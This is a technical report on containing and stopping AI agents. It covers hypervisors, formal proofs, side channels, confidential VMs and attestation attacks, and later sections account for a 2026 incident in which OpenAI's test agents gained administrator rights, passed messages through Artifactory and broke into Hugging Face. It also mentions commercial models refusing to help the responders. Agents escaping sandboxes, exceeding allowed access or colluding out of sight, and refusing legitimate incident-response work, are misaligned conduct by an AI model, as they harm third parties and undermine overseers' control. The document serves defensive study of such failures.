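An agent with administrator rights inside gVisor controls only gVisor's imitation of Linux. To reach the host, it would first need to exploit a flaw in gVisor and then, usually, a second one in the host's kernel. gVisor is written in Go, which prevents many of the same memory errors as Rust.

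Firecracker isolates the guest with the processor's virtualization features and lets it run a real Linux kernel. gVisor can use those features but doesn't need them, so it also works on rented cloud servers that don't allow nested virtual machines. Because gVisor has to reproduce Linux's system calls itself, some programs run slowly or not at all. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed in a Firecracker machine, apart from programs that need particular hardware.

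Stopping an agent works much the same way in Firecracker and gVisor. Each sandbox is a set of processes on the host, and ending them ends everything inside. With gVisor, though, the company loses the separate virtual processors and memory maps that much of its introspection and single-stepping would depend on. Firecracker is probably the better choice for a coding agent that needs administrator rights and unusual tools, while gVisor suits agents that run short scripts.

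### What a formal proof establishes

Testing can find errors in a hypervisor, but it can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. A formal proof covers all inputs. To write one, people describe the program and the processor mathematically, state a property the program should have, and have a computer check each step of the proof that it does.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the most basic jobs, such as scheduling and memory protection, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed its first proof in 2009. The team wrote a specification of what the kernel may do, and proved that

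behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows

Anything true of every behaviour in the specification is then also true of the code. For example, if the specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, neither does the code. The proof also rules out crashes and out-of-bounds writes in the kernel, since the specification includes neither. Later proofs showed that the specification prevents programs from changing or learning one another's data when permissions are set correctly. For some processors, researchers also checked the compiled kernel, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

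The proof of the 2009 kernel, which had about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. At the same rate, about 435 lines per person-year, a proof of KVM's 120,000 lines would take some 275 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a larger program interact in more ways.

In 2021, researchers at Columbia University published SeKVM, a version of the KVM hypervisor that takes less work to verify. They split KVM into a small core and everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. The core runs at a higher privilege level and alone controls which memory each guest can use. The researchers then had to verify only the core, and could assume that an attacker controlled the rest.

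| | seL4 | SeKVM |
|---|---|---|
| Property proved | The kernel does only what its specification allows | The host's Linux kernel and other guests can't read or change a guest's data |
| Code covered | About 8,700 lines of C | About 3,800 lines of C and assembly |
| Effort | About 20 person-years, including tools | About 2 person-years |
| Assumption about hardware | The processor behaves as described; one core runs the kernel | The Arm processor behaves as described; several cores may run |
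| Assumption about boot | The kernel starts in a correct state | A trusted boot process loads the right core |
| Assumption about devices | Devices can't write to protected memory | The same, enforced by an IOMMU |

The difference in the first row matters for shutting down an agent because SeKVM's proof covers secrecy and integrity but doesn't guarantee that a guest will run when it should or stop when told to. The untrusted Linux kernel still decides when each virtual processor runs. If the coding agent escaped into that kernel, SeKVM's core would keep it out of other guests' memory, but the agent could refuse the company's stop command. The core would also prevent the company's monitoring tools from reading the memory of `agent-vm`, unless it allowed an exception.

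seL4 comes closer to what the company needs, because suspending a running program is one of the operations in its specification. A guest on seL4 has its own helper program to simulate devices, as with QEMU. Nobody has proved that program correct, but if the guest takes it over, the kernel still confines it, and a separate control program can suspend both. The company would have to use one of the configurations that the proofs cover. It would also give up most of the tools that cloud operators rely on. Amazon looked at two other very small hypervisors, Muen and Nova, before building Firecracker, and concluded that neither was mature or flexible enough for its services.

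### Why a proof can miss a leak

A proof of secrecy compares two runs of the system that differ only in one guest's secret. It shows that another guest ends both runs with the same memory and registers, so the secret can't have leaked to it.

Suppose the secret affects which data is in a shared cache. A read by the guest takes 4 nanoseconds in one run, because the data is in the cache, and 80 nanoseconds in the other, because the data has to come from main memory. The read returns the same value both times. If the theorem's model of the processor has no cache or clock, the two runs are identical in the model and the theorem holds. On a real processor, the guest can time the read and learn something about the secret.

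In such a case the proof is still valid, but only for a simpler machine than the real one. VMScape depended on the branch predictor, which the usual models also leave out. Adding these parts to the model is difficult because manufacturers publish little about how they work. Researchers on seL4 have proposed giving each program its own share of the caches and clearing the other shared parts whenever the core switches between programs. This works only if the processor has an instruction that actually clears them.

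Smaller code doesn't solve the problem either. Ubuntu warns that VMScape is likely to affect programs other than QEMU that use KVM. Agache and colleagues recommend several settings against leaks, including turning off the feature that runs two threads on one core, and they expect operators to have to add more as researchers find new leaks.

### Patching and dedicated hosts

Nothing inside `agent-vm` can repair its host. iTnews reports that operators had to install a new host kernel and restart the server to fix PwnEscape. A company that rents its virtual machines has to wait for its provider to do this, and may have trouble finding out whether the provider has done it.

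Fixes can take weeks to arrive. AMD disclosed VMScape on 11 September 2025. Ubuntu released its first patched kernels on 30 October and the last on 11 November, so Ubuntu hosts waited 49 to 61 days for an official fix. Linux developers accepted a fix for PwnEscape into their networking code on 8 October 2026, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing updates at the end of that month. In the meantime, Netcup began restarting its servers with patched kernels and Hetzner installed a temporary filter, according to Clubic. More fixes may follow, since Gerke reports that the first one's developer regards it as an additional safeguard and that a fuller check of data from guests is still to come.

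Restarting a host means stopping or moving every guest on it, which tempts operators to delay. The company can make restarts easier by running agents on hosts that staff can empty within an hour or so. Amazon replaces a host's entire software image when it patches, because it found that long-lived servers come to differ from one another as they receive different sequences of updates. It also checks that every patch has reached the whole fleet.

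A dedicated host runs guests for only one customer, which greatly reduces what an escape or a leak can expose because the server holds nobody else's data. It costs little extra for a company with hundreds of agents, which can fill whole servers, but a company with one agent would pay for a mostly idle machine. An agent that escapes could still expose the work of other agents on the same host, so a company with many agents should keep those that handle customer records on separate servers from those that browse the web.

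A dedicated host makes the hardware controls beneath the hypervisor much easier to use, though it doesn't make the hypervisor's stop command more reliable. Staff may hesitate to cut the power to a server when fifty customers share it, but they can do so at any time if it runs only their own agents.

### Two layers that share a flaw

Attacks on VMware's customers began before the patch, so patching couldn't have prevented them. A second boundary might stop attacks like these if the attacker needs another flaw to get through it. The VMX process had such a boundary, but it failed because the attackers exploited a second flaw to get past it.

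A second boundary adds much less protection when one flaw defeats both. Many servers confine a program in a container and also apply SELinux, a set of access rules, but the Linux kernel enforces both. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a flaw in the kernel's network code let a user leave the container, bypass SELinux and become the host's administrator. Red Hat has since released fixes for all the affected products.

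Suppose that a skilled attacker has a 2 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw that is specific to the first layer, and the same chance for the second. The attacker also has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in something both layers depend on, such as the host's kernel. If *c* is the chance of the common flaw and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of the specific ones, and the three are independent, both layers fail with probability

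*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0104

or about 1 in 96. Each layer alone fails in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3 per cent of attacks, so treating the two as independent would give about 0.09 per cent, less than a tenth of the true risk.

The same formula shows where to spend effort.

| Change | Probability that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.04% |
| Halve the specific flaws in both layers | 1.01% |
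| Add a third layer with the same dependence | 1.00% |
| Halve the chance of the common flaw | 0.54% |
| Remove the common dependence | 0.04% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if a shared flaw is much more likely than two separate flaws together, adding layers on the same kernel soon stops reducing the risk.

Firecracker and its jailer partly fit this description. The jailer would be a real obstacle to a guest that had exploited the April flaw, because that flaw was in Firecracker's own code. But the host's kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, so an attacker who could write to the kernel's memory might be able to remove them. AWS describes the jailer as a second line of defence, which is fair for attacks that exploit Firecracker's own code.

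Putting one virtual machine inside another can also provide less protection than expected. The agent would have to escape from two hypervisors, but if both are KVM, it may be able to use the same flaw to escape from each. The outer host would also have to allow nesting, which exposes the code behind Januscape and the November flaw.

Running gVisor inside `agent-vm` makes the two layers of isolation more independent, because gVisor and KVM are different programs written in different languages, and the agent would control neither the guest's real kernel nor its drivers. However, some of the agent's tools may not work under gVisor. Both layers would also still share a processor, so the company would still need the hardware controls beneath the hypervisor.

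## Encrypted virtual machines that the hypervisor cannot read

A hypervisor can normally read everything in a guest's memory. This helps a company investigate its own agents, but it is a risk for a company that rents its servers, because a dishonest employee of the cloud provider or an intruder on the host could copy customers' records or the weights of a private model. A confidential VM reduces this risk because the processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. Whoever controls the hypervisor can still stop the VM, but can no longer use the hypervisor to learn much about what the VM is doing.

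Suppose the company moves `agent-vm` and `model-vm` to a cloud provider and runs both as confidential VMs. The provider controls the host, and the company controls the software inside the guests.

### Who holds the keys

In AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the processor generates an encryption key for each confidential VM and keeps it where no software can read it, so neither the provider nor the company ever has the key. The processor encrypts the guest's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back.

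The processor also has to hide the guest's registers. AMD's processors encrypt them whenever the guest exits to the hypervisor, according to a white paper by AMD (2020). Intel puts its own program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the guests. The module saves the registers' contents in protected memory and clears the registers before the hypervisor runs again.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering. Suppose `agent-vm` keeps a list of cancelled passwords in memory. The hypervisor could save an encrypted copy of the list, wait for the company to cancel another password, and put the old copy back without reading either version. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a guest reading its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The processor keeps a table of which guest owns each page of memory and the address at which that guest uses it, and only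 the owner can write to the page.

The hypervisor might instead redirect the guest's address to a different page. It would first have to enter that page in the table, but the processor marks every new entry as not yet accepted, and only the guest can accept it. The guest's next read of that address therefore causes an exception. Since the guest has already accepted a page at that address, it can conclude that the host is interfering.

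A confidential VM still has to use disks and networks, so it marks some memory pages as shared with the host. The host can refuse or delay anything that passes through these pages. It can also read the contents unless software in the guest has encrypted them, which is why AMD recommends encrypting network traffic and the whole disk.

GPUs need similar protection. Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM on the main processor (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU can't read the guest's encrypted memory directly, so software in the guest encrypts the data again and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. If both processors support it, an encrypted link can replace the buffer.

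### What the host can still do

These designs protect a guest's secrets but do not guarantee that the guest will run. AMD says that the hypervisor can always regain control, for example through a timer interrupt, and can end a guest at any time without its consent. Intel states that protecting a guest against denial of service by the hypervisor is not a security objective. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, says that the hypervisor "retains control of resource allocation and scheduling". Cloud providers need this control to share servers among customers and reclaim them.

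AMD also warns that its white paper describes design goals, which products may not meet. A guest that traps a processor core, as described earlier, would seriously test the claim about regaining control, so the provider still needs a way to cut the server's power.

**Pausing** works much as before, except that QEMU can no longer read the paused machine's registers. A GPU may still finish the work it already has. According to Nvidia's *Hopper Confidential Computing* slides, the host keeps limited access to the GPU, such as the ability to reset it.

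**Introspection** fails almost completely. On an AMD processor, the host reads only encrypted bytes from the guest's memory, and on an Intel processor it reads a fixed pattern. The protection also covers devices, so a network card that reads the guest's memory, as Nvidia's Argus does, would get nothing more. An AMD hypervisor can still mark a page as read-only in its own tables, but it can't determine whether that page holds the guest's kernel or other data. Intel's debugging features work only if someone authorised them when creating the guest, so staff can't turn them on after an incident.

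The host can save a snapshot of a confidential VM but can't read it. A small security processor on AMD's chips adds an authentication tag to each page that the hypervisor moves to disk, and checks the tag before the page returns to memory. To move the whole VM to another server, the host needs a migration agent, which is a separate confidential VM, not an AI agent. The migration agent receives the paused VM's state and controls where it may go. Somebody has to assign the migration agent when the VM first starts, so the company can save and resume the VM only if it planned for this in advance.

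**Forced stop.** The host can end the guest as easily as before, with the same loss of its memory.

Staff can still cut a suspect machine's network connection, pause the machine and copy its disk, which the company can decrypt later if it has kept the disk key. They can't copy the memory in a form that an investigator could read, so they should collect whatever evidence a monitor inside the machine can provide before they end it.

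### Attestation step by step

A dishonest provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was confidential. Before the company sends any secrets, it needs proof of what is running. Suppose it operates a key server on its own premises. With an AMD processor, the exchange could go as follows:

1. **Measurement.** The hypervisor loads the guest's starting image, which contains no secrets. The security processor computes a hash of the image's contents and their layout in memory. This hash is the launch digest.
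2. **Request.** The key server sends the guest a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The guest creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private, and requests a report that includes a hash of the public key and the nonce.
3. **Signature.** The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to that chip and its current firmware.
4. **Verification.** The key server checks the signature, the firmware version, the launch digest and the nonce.
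5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the disk key with the guest's public key and sends it. Only the guest has the private key needed to decrypt it.

If H is the hash function, the report has the form

report = Sign(launch digest, firmware versions, H(public key, nonce))

The digest reveals whether the image was modified, and the nonce shows that the report is new. The hash of the public key keeps the host from substituting its own key to obtain the secret. AMD derives the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers in a way that prevents old firmware from producing a newer version's key.

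Intel's process is similar, but a separate protected program signs the final report. The same method can protect a model's weights. The company stores the weights for `model-vm` in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only after the guest has also checked a signed report from the GPU.

The launch digest describes only the starting image. The coding agent has administrator rights and may install new software minutes later, without changing the digest. Intel provides additional registers where the guest can record code it loads while running, but a guest under the agent's control might not record everything. Even a complete record would identify the software and the model without showing how the model will behave.

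### Withholding keys as a control

Attestation lets the company prevent restarts. If the company forces `agent-vm` to stop and tells the key server to reject that image, a new copy can't unlock the encrypted disk. A scheduler may still replace the machine, but the replacement won't run past its boot code. This works even if the provider ignores the company's request to keep the machine off, as long as the provider has no other copy of the disk key.

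Withholding a key does not stop a virtual machine that already has it. Suppose `model-vm` receives the key to its weights at 9:00 and the company withdraws permission at 14:00. By then the weights are in the GPU's memory in a usable form, and `model-vm` can keep answering requests until the host stops it or it fails.

Short leases would help only partly. The company could program the guest to request permission from the key server every ten minutes and erase the weights if the server refused, but an agent with administrator rights could remove that instruction. The guest could then keep using the decrypted weights without approval. Short-lived passwords avoid this problem because an outside service checks them each time they are used.

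A virtual machine can also restart without requesting a key from the key server. A machine resumed from saved memory already contains its keys, so the company has to prevent the migration agent from restoring it. AMD's processors can also give a guest a key tied to the chip for storing secrets. If the guest used that key for its disk, it could unlock the disk again on the same chip without outside approval. An AI agent that could read the disk key might also have sent a copy elsewhere. Restarting from a clean disk under a new key makes that copy useless, except for decrypting data that somebody has already taken.

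### A threat model that trusts the guest

Encryption helps when the company is honest and the provider may not be. It is a problem when an honest provider is hosting an agent that has started to misbehave. The processor can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives the host the same restricted view in both.

AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor as possibly malicious and the confidential VM as fully trusted. In `agent-vm`, the trusted VM includes an AI agent with administrator rights. Using the hypervisor as an off switch requires the opposite assumption, that the guest may be hostile and the host is trustworthy.

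The host can still measure processor time, disk activity and the volume of network traffic, and it can see the addresses that the guest contacts. Researchers have shown that it can also learn from how the guest uses its memory. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool of that name, built by researchers, that traces the memory access patterns of confidential VMs on Intel processors. AMD says that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent such side channels. In principle, an honest provider could use these patterns to guess which program is running, but they would reveal even less about an agent's purpose than readable memory does.

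Whether to use encryption therefore depends on whom the company most needs to keep out. If it owns the server and employs everyone with access to it, introspection may matter more than keeping secrets from its own staff. A developer that sends valuable weights to another company's data centre has more reason to use encryption, but it then has to run the monitoring somewhere other than the hypervisor.

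### Putting a monitor inside the encrypted machine

One compromise is to place a trusted monitor inside the confidential VM, with more privileges than the agent. AMD supports this by dividing a guest into up to four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most privileged. A more privileged level can decide which pages a less privileged one may read, write or execute. Level 0 initially has full access to each private page, and the other levels have no access until level 0 grants it.

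The company could run the agent's Linux system at level 3 and a small monitor at level 0. The agent's administrator rights would apply only within level 3. The monitor could read the Linux kernel's memory and make parts of it read-only, much as Livewire did from outside the virtual machine. AMD's design also assigns each virtual processor to a level, so the host might be able to halt the agent's virtual processors while the monitor keeps running and copies evidence from the agent's memory.

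Attestation lets the company enforce the arrangement. The monitor is part of the starting image, so the key server can refuse to release keys to any machine that starts without it. The provider doesn't need to see the guest's data, but must rely on the monitor to report problems accurately.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a larger system of this kind that puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses three of AMD's levels.

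| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor that verifies the software at startup and controls access to memory |
| 1 | The operating system and an orchestrator, which starts agents, checks their requests and keeps a log |
| 2 | The agents, and a separate service that runs the model on a confidential GPU |

An agent in Omega has no direct access to the network or disk. To use a tool or contact another agent, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the request against a policy. A policy might allow the agent to make only one purchase, from one approved server. The orchestrator forwards permitted requests and returns an error for forbidden ones. It records both in a log designed to reveal any later alteration.

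Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with prompts that tried to make agents misuse their tools. Depending on the type of attack, 90 to 100 per cent succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. However, the tools were simulated, and the researchers wrote each policy with a known attack in mind. For one of the five types, the defence also relied on a person refusing to approve the action. The results show that the orchestrator can enforce a suitable rule, but not that a company would think of that rule beforehand.

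The policies only partly restored the agents' ordinary work. One model chose the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts under normal conditions and 71 per cent when its instructions had been poisoned. Turning on the policies raised the poisoned figure to 81 per cent, because the error messages sometimes led the model to correct its call. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 1.7 seconds for a request to the model.

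Omega also starts agents much faster than a system that gives each one its own confidential VM. Omega started an agent in about a tenth of a second, while a confidential VM took about 18 seconds to boot. Each step of a task took 36 per cent longer on average in Omega than in ordinary containers, which had no encryption.

These measurements have a major gap because the prototype ran without AMD's privilege levels and without the verified startup. Bodea and colleagues estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time, but they did not test whether the levels would contain a hostile agent. They also excluded side channels, physical attacks and denial of service from their threat model.

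When many agents share one confidential VM, the host can't tell them apart, so forcing the VM to stop would end all of them. The orchestrator has an internal command for deleting a single agent, but the interface described for users only lets them submit tasks, fetch results and request attestation. A company that adopted this design would need to add a command for stopping individual agents and protect it from the agents themselves.

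### Attacks on the encryption and the reports

Confidential VMs depend on the processor keeping its keys secret. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that attackers can obtain these keys, especially with physical access to the server.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated a physical attack on recent Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They obtained attestation keys from Intel machines, which let them sign false reports for unprotected guests. They also passed Nvidia's attestation checks while running GPU workloads without protection. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM.

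A false report undermines key release as a control because the company's key server would send the weights to a machine with no encryption and perhaps no monitor, and the attacker could keep a copy. Bodea and colleagues proved mathematically that Omega's attestation protocol identifies a genuine Omega system, but their proof assumes that the reports from the processor and GPU are trustworthy.

The makers regard such attacks as outside what their products are meant to prevent. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not correct the memory encryption in current processors through a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about a method that could let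 someone with physical access and control of the host read and change a guest's memory.

SecurityWeek reports a similar exchange over Battering RAM, another physical attack. Intel recommended physical security and pointed to an additional encryption feature in some of its processors. The researchers said that no software or firmware update could remove the vulnerability.

An attack called Fabricked, made public in 2026, needs no physical access, which makes it more worrying for customers of a well-guarded data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious host could use flaws in how AMD processors set up memory at startup to read and change a confidential VM's memory, and could also forge attestation reports. The researchers said the attack worked every time.

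These attacks give a dishonest host access to the guest's secrets, including any keys that the company had hoped to withhold later, but the host can still stop the guest. Some operators have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by releasing secrets only to a list of approved processors. The company's key server could keep such a list, but this would not help against Fabricked if the provider's own host were compromised. Requiring the latest firmware would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the Intel machine from which the researchers took the keys counted as fully up to date.

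## Detecting trouble, deciding to stop and acting in time

A company that can stop `agent-vm` in a second may still take days to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI began ending the tests six days after the attack was over. More than three weeks earlier, its staff had investigated a warning and advised against stopping.

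### Counting the actions before a stop

The number of things an agent can do before someone stops it is roughly

actions before the stop = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Detection ends when an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Deciding ends with an order to stop, and halting ends when the agent can do nothing more.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over those 107.8 hours, the agents averaged about 163 actions per hour, or one every 22 seconds.

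At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the stop, and staff began ending the test runs at 17:37. The table shows how many actions the agents would take during each delay, assuming that they kept up the same pace from 9 July onwards and that a forced stop takes 10 seconds.

| Stage | Duration | Actions at 163 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 249 hours 35 minutes | About 40,700 |
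| Decide | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 910 |
| Halt | 10 seconds | Fewer than 1 |

A switch that worked in a millisecond would prevent less than one action out of more than 41,000. Detecting the attack a day sooner would prevent about 3,900, and deciding within half an hour would prevent about 830. In reality, the attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face had detected and contained it alone, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). A faster switch at OpenAI could not have prevented any of the 17,600 actions unless somebody had used it sooner.

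The average rate is only a rough guide, because activity varied from day to day and some actions do far more harm than others. Help Net Security describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. If half the actions took place in the last 24 hours, the rate that day was about 367 per hour, and each hour of delay allowed more than twice as many actions as the average suggests.

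A fast switch matters when detection and decision are fast too. Suppose a program in `agent-vm` starts sending 1,000 harmful requests per second to the customer database, and an automatic rule detects them and triggers a stop within 10 milliseconds. If halting then takes 10 seconds, about 10,000 requests reach the database, compared with about 15 if it takes 5 milliseconds. Sentry's claimed speed would therefore help most with violations that a fixed rule can detect.

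### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted as a shared service.

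In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had used Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that date. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning the next day. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

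Detection had therefore worked within about a day of the takeover, and the weakness was in the decision about how to respond. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. The alert may have been hard to judge, because some network scanning is expected in a test of hacking ability. But the responders knew that agents were using a shared service in a way nobody had intended, and pausing one test would probably have done little harm.

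The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then brought a rebuilt version online, removed the password many test runs had shared and blocked the flaw the agents had used.

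OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The fixes had closed one route through Artifactory, but the agents still had access to the service and a reason to look for another route. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

If the delay is counted from the alert of 27 June, most of the delay in the table was in deciding whether to stop. OpenAI began the stop on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

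### From the attack to the last shutdown

On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. The second tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

Over the next four days, agents used credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to search for answers to their test. They took administrator control of one of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Stopping a single agent's virtual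 machine would have barely slowed the group.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, took control of a server running one of its containers, and created a new administrator account. An agent also solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the stop began.

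On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from running at all. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them, but the company had already replaced two because of the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

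Halting the agents completely took much longer than 10 seconds. By 23 July, staff had reported that all tasks using that family of research models were shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. A faster switch would not have helped OpenAI find what was still running any sooner. Stopping the models at OpenAI also could not have removed the programs that agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers, which Hugging Face had to deal with itself.

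### Which boundaries failed

| Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|
| The sandbox within its virtual machine | Two agents gained administrator rights in the surrounding virtual machine |
| Network controls | They blocked direct internet access, but agents went through Artifactory |
| Artifactory | Agents took administrator control of it repeatedly |
| A container on a cloud server | Agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to take control of the server |
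| The hypervisor | OpenAI reports no flaw |

The coding agent has administrator rights inside its virtual machine from the start, but having them does not mean it has escaped the machine. The agents that took over a server on 19 July escaped from a container through the shared kernel. As far as OpenAI's account shows, an operator could still have forcibly stopped the agents' virtual machines from outside.

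This is only weak evidence that the hypervisor was strong, because OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to attack one, and the agents had an easier way out through a service they were allowed to use. The network controls did work against an agent that controlled its whole virtual machine, but they failed because they permitted traffic to a program that could make requests on the agent's behalf.

### OpenAI's promised changes

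OpenAI's first changes reduced what an agent could reach. From 20 July, it required every task in this research environment to run in a microVM, initially with no outside network access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. Its longer-term plan requires virtual machines for risky or untrusted code and two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. The plan also requires supporting services such as Artifactory to be isolated, restricted or replaced.

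Under the plan, OpenAI also tries to shorten each delay in the formula. To detect trouble sooner, it is extending a system that examines models' written reasoning and tool use. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity coming to light. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

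This rule could have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the test continue. If notifying staff and deciding what to do each took 30 minutes, agents acting at the July rate could take about 163 actions in that time. But the rule relies on staff following it, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and stop tests by the type of agent, task or workload. This would help when hundreds of agents are spread over many machines. A new response plan will specify who can order a pause, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI will restore access to the affected models only one task at a time, with extra restrictions.

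OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. It also has not given a false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged nearly every cybersecurity test would have caught this one too.

### Three kinds of trigger

A person, an automatic rule or a missing signal can trigger a stop.

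| Trigger | Typical delay | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human order | Minutes to hours | Ambiguous behaviour that needs judgment | Staff may be absent, unsure or wrong |
| Automatic rule | Milliseconds to seconds | Actions that are clearly forbidden | Harm may look like ordinary work, and ordinary work may break the rule |
| Lost heartbeat | A waiting period set in advance | Failure of a monitor or its connection | A network fault can cause a stop, and an intruder can keep sending the signal |

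People take longest to order a shutdown when the evidence is hard to read. Hugging Face found that leading commercial AI models refused to help it reconstruct the attack, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese model on its own computers to process more than 17,000 log events, according to Help Net Security. A company should test its investigation tools on realistic attack records before an attack happens.

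Requiring several people to agree protects against one person's bad decision but adds delay. Guillotine's voting rule reduces the delay by requiring fewer votes to restrict a model than to release it. A company could go further and let any member of its on-call staff pause an agent but require two to restart it.

Automatic rules work best on facts that the host can check, such as `agent-vm` contacting the management network. In that case, the company could immediately disconnect the machine from the network and pause it. A rule that responds to a vague sign, such as an unusual number of requests, should usually alert staff first.

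A heartbeat covers cases where the monitor has failed and can't raise an alert. Guillotine uses one between its control console and hypervisor. The host could pause `agent-vm` if an external monitor had sent no valid signal for 30 seconds. OpenAI's plan to end tests when staff don't answer is similar, with a person's reply in place of the signal.

The three triggers can work together. An automatic rule can pause the machine, a person can then decide what to do with it, and a missed heartbeat can pause it if the monitor fails.

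### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, one of which is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 10 false alerts and one true alert, so about 1 alert in 11 is true. Staff may start dismissing alerts even though the monitor is very accurate.

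Whether they should pause a task depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of an unnecessary pause, and *H* the harm that waiting would allow if the alert is real. Pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. A pause is therefore the better choice if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a pause costs $500 and waiting could allow $100,000 of harm, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that an alert is real exceeds about 0.5 per cent. An alert with a 1 in 11 chance of being real, or about 9 per cent, is far above that threshold. But if a forced stop would destroy $20,000 worth of work, its threshold would be about 17 per cent, so staff should first pause the task and investigate. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a forced stop, so staff can act on weaker evidence.

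The formula compares stopping now with waiting. The harm the agent might do is often the hardest number to estimate. An agent that has found a way onto the internet may do nothing further or may attack another company. Pausing an agent can also cause harm, for example if it controls equipment that has no safe fallback.

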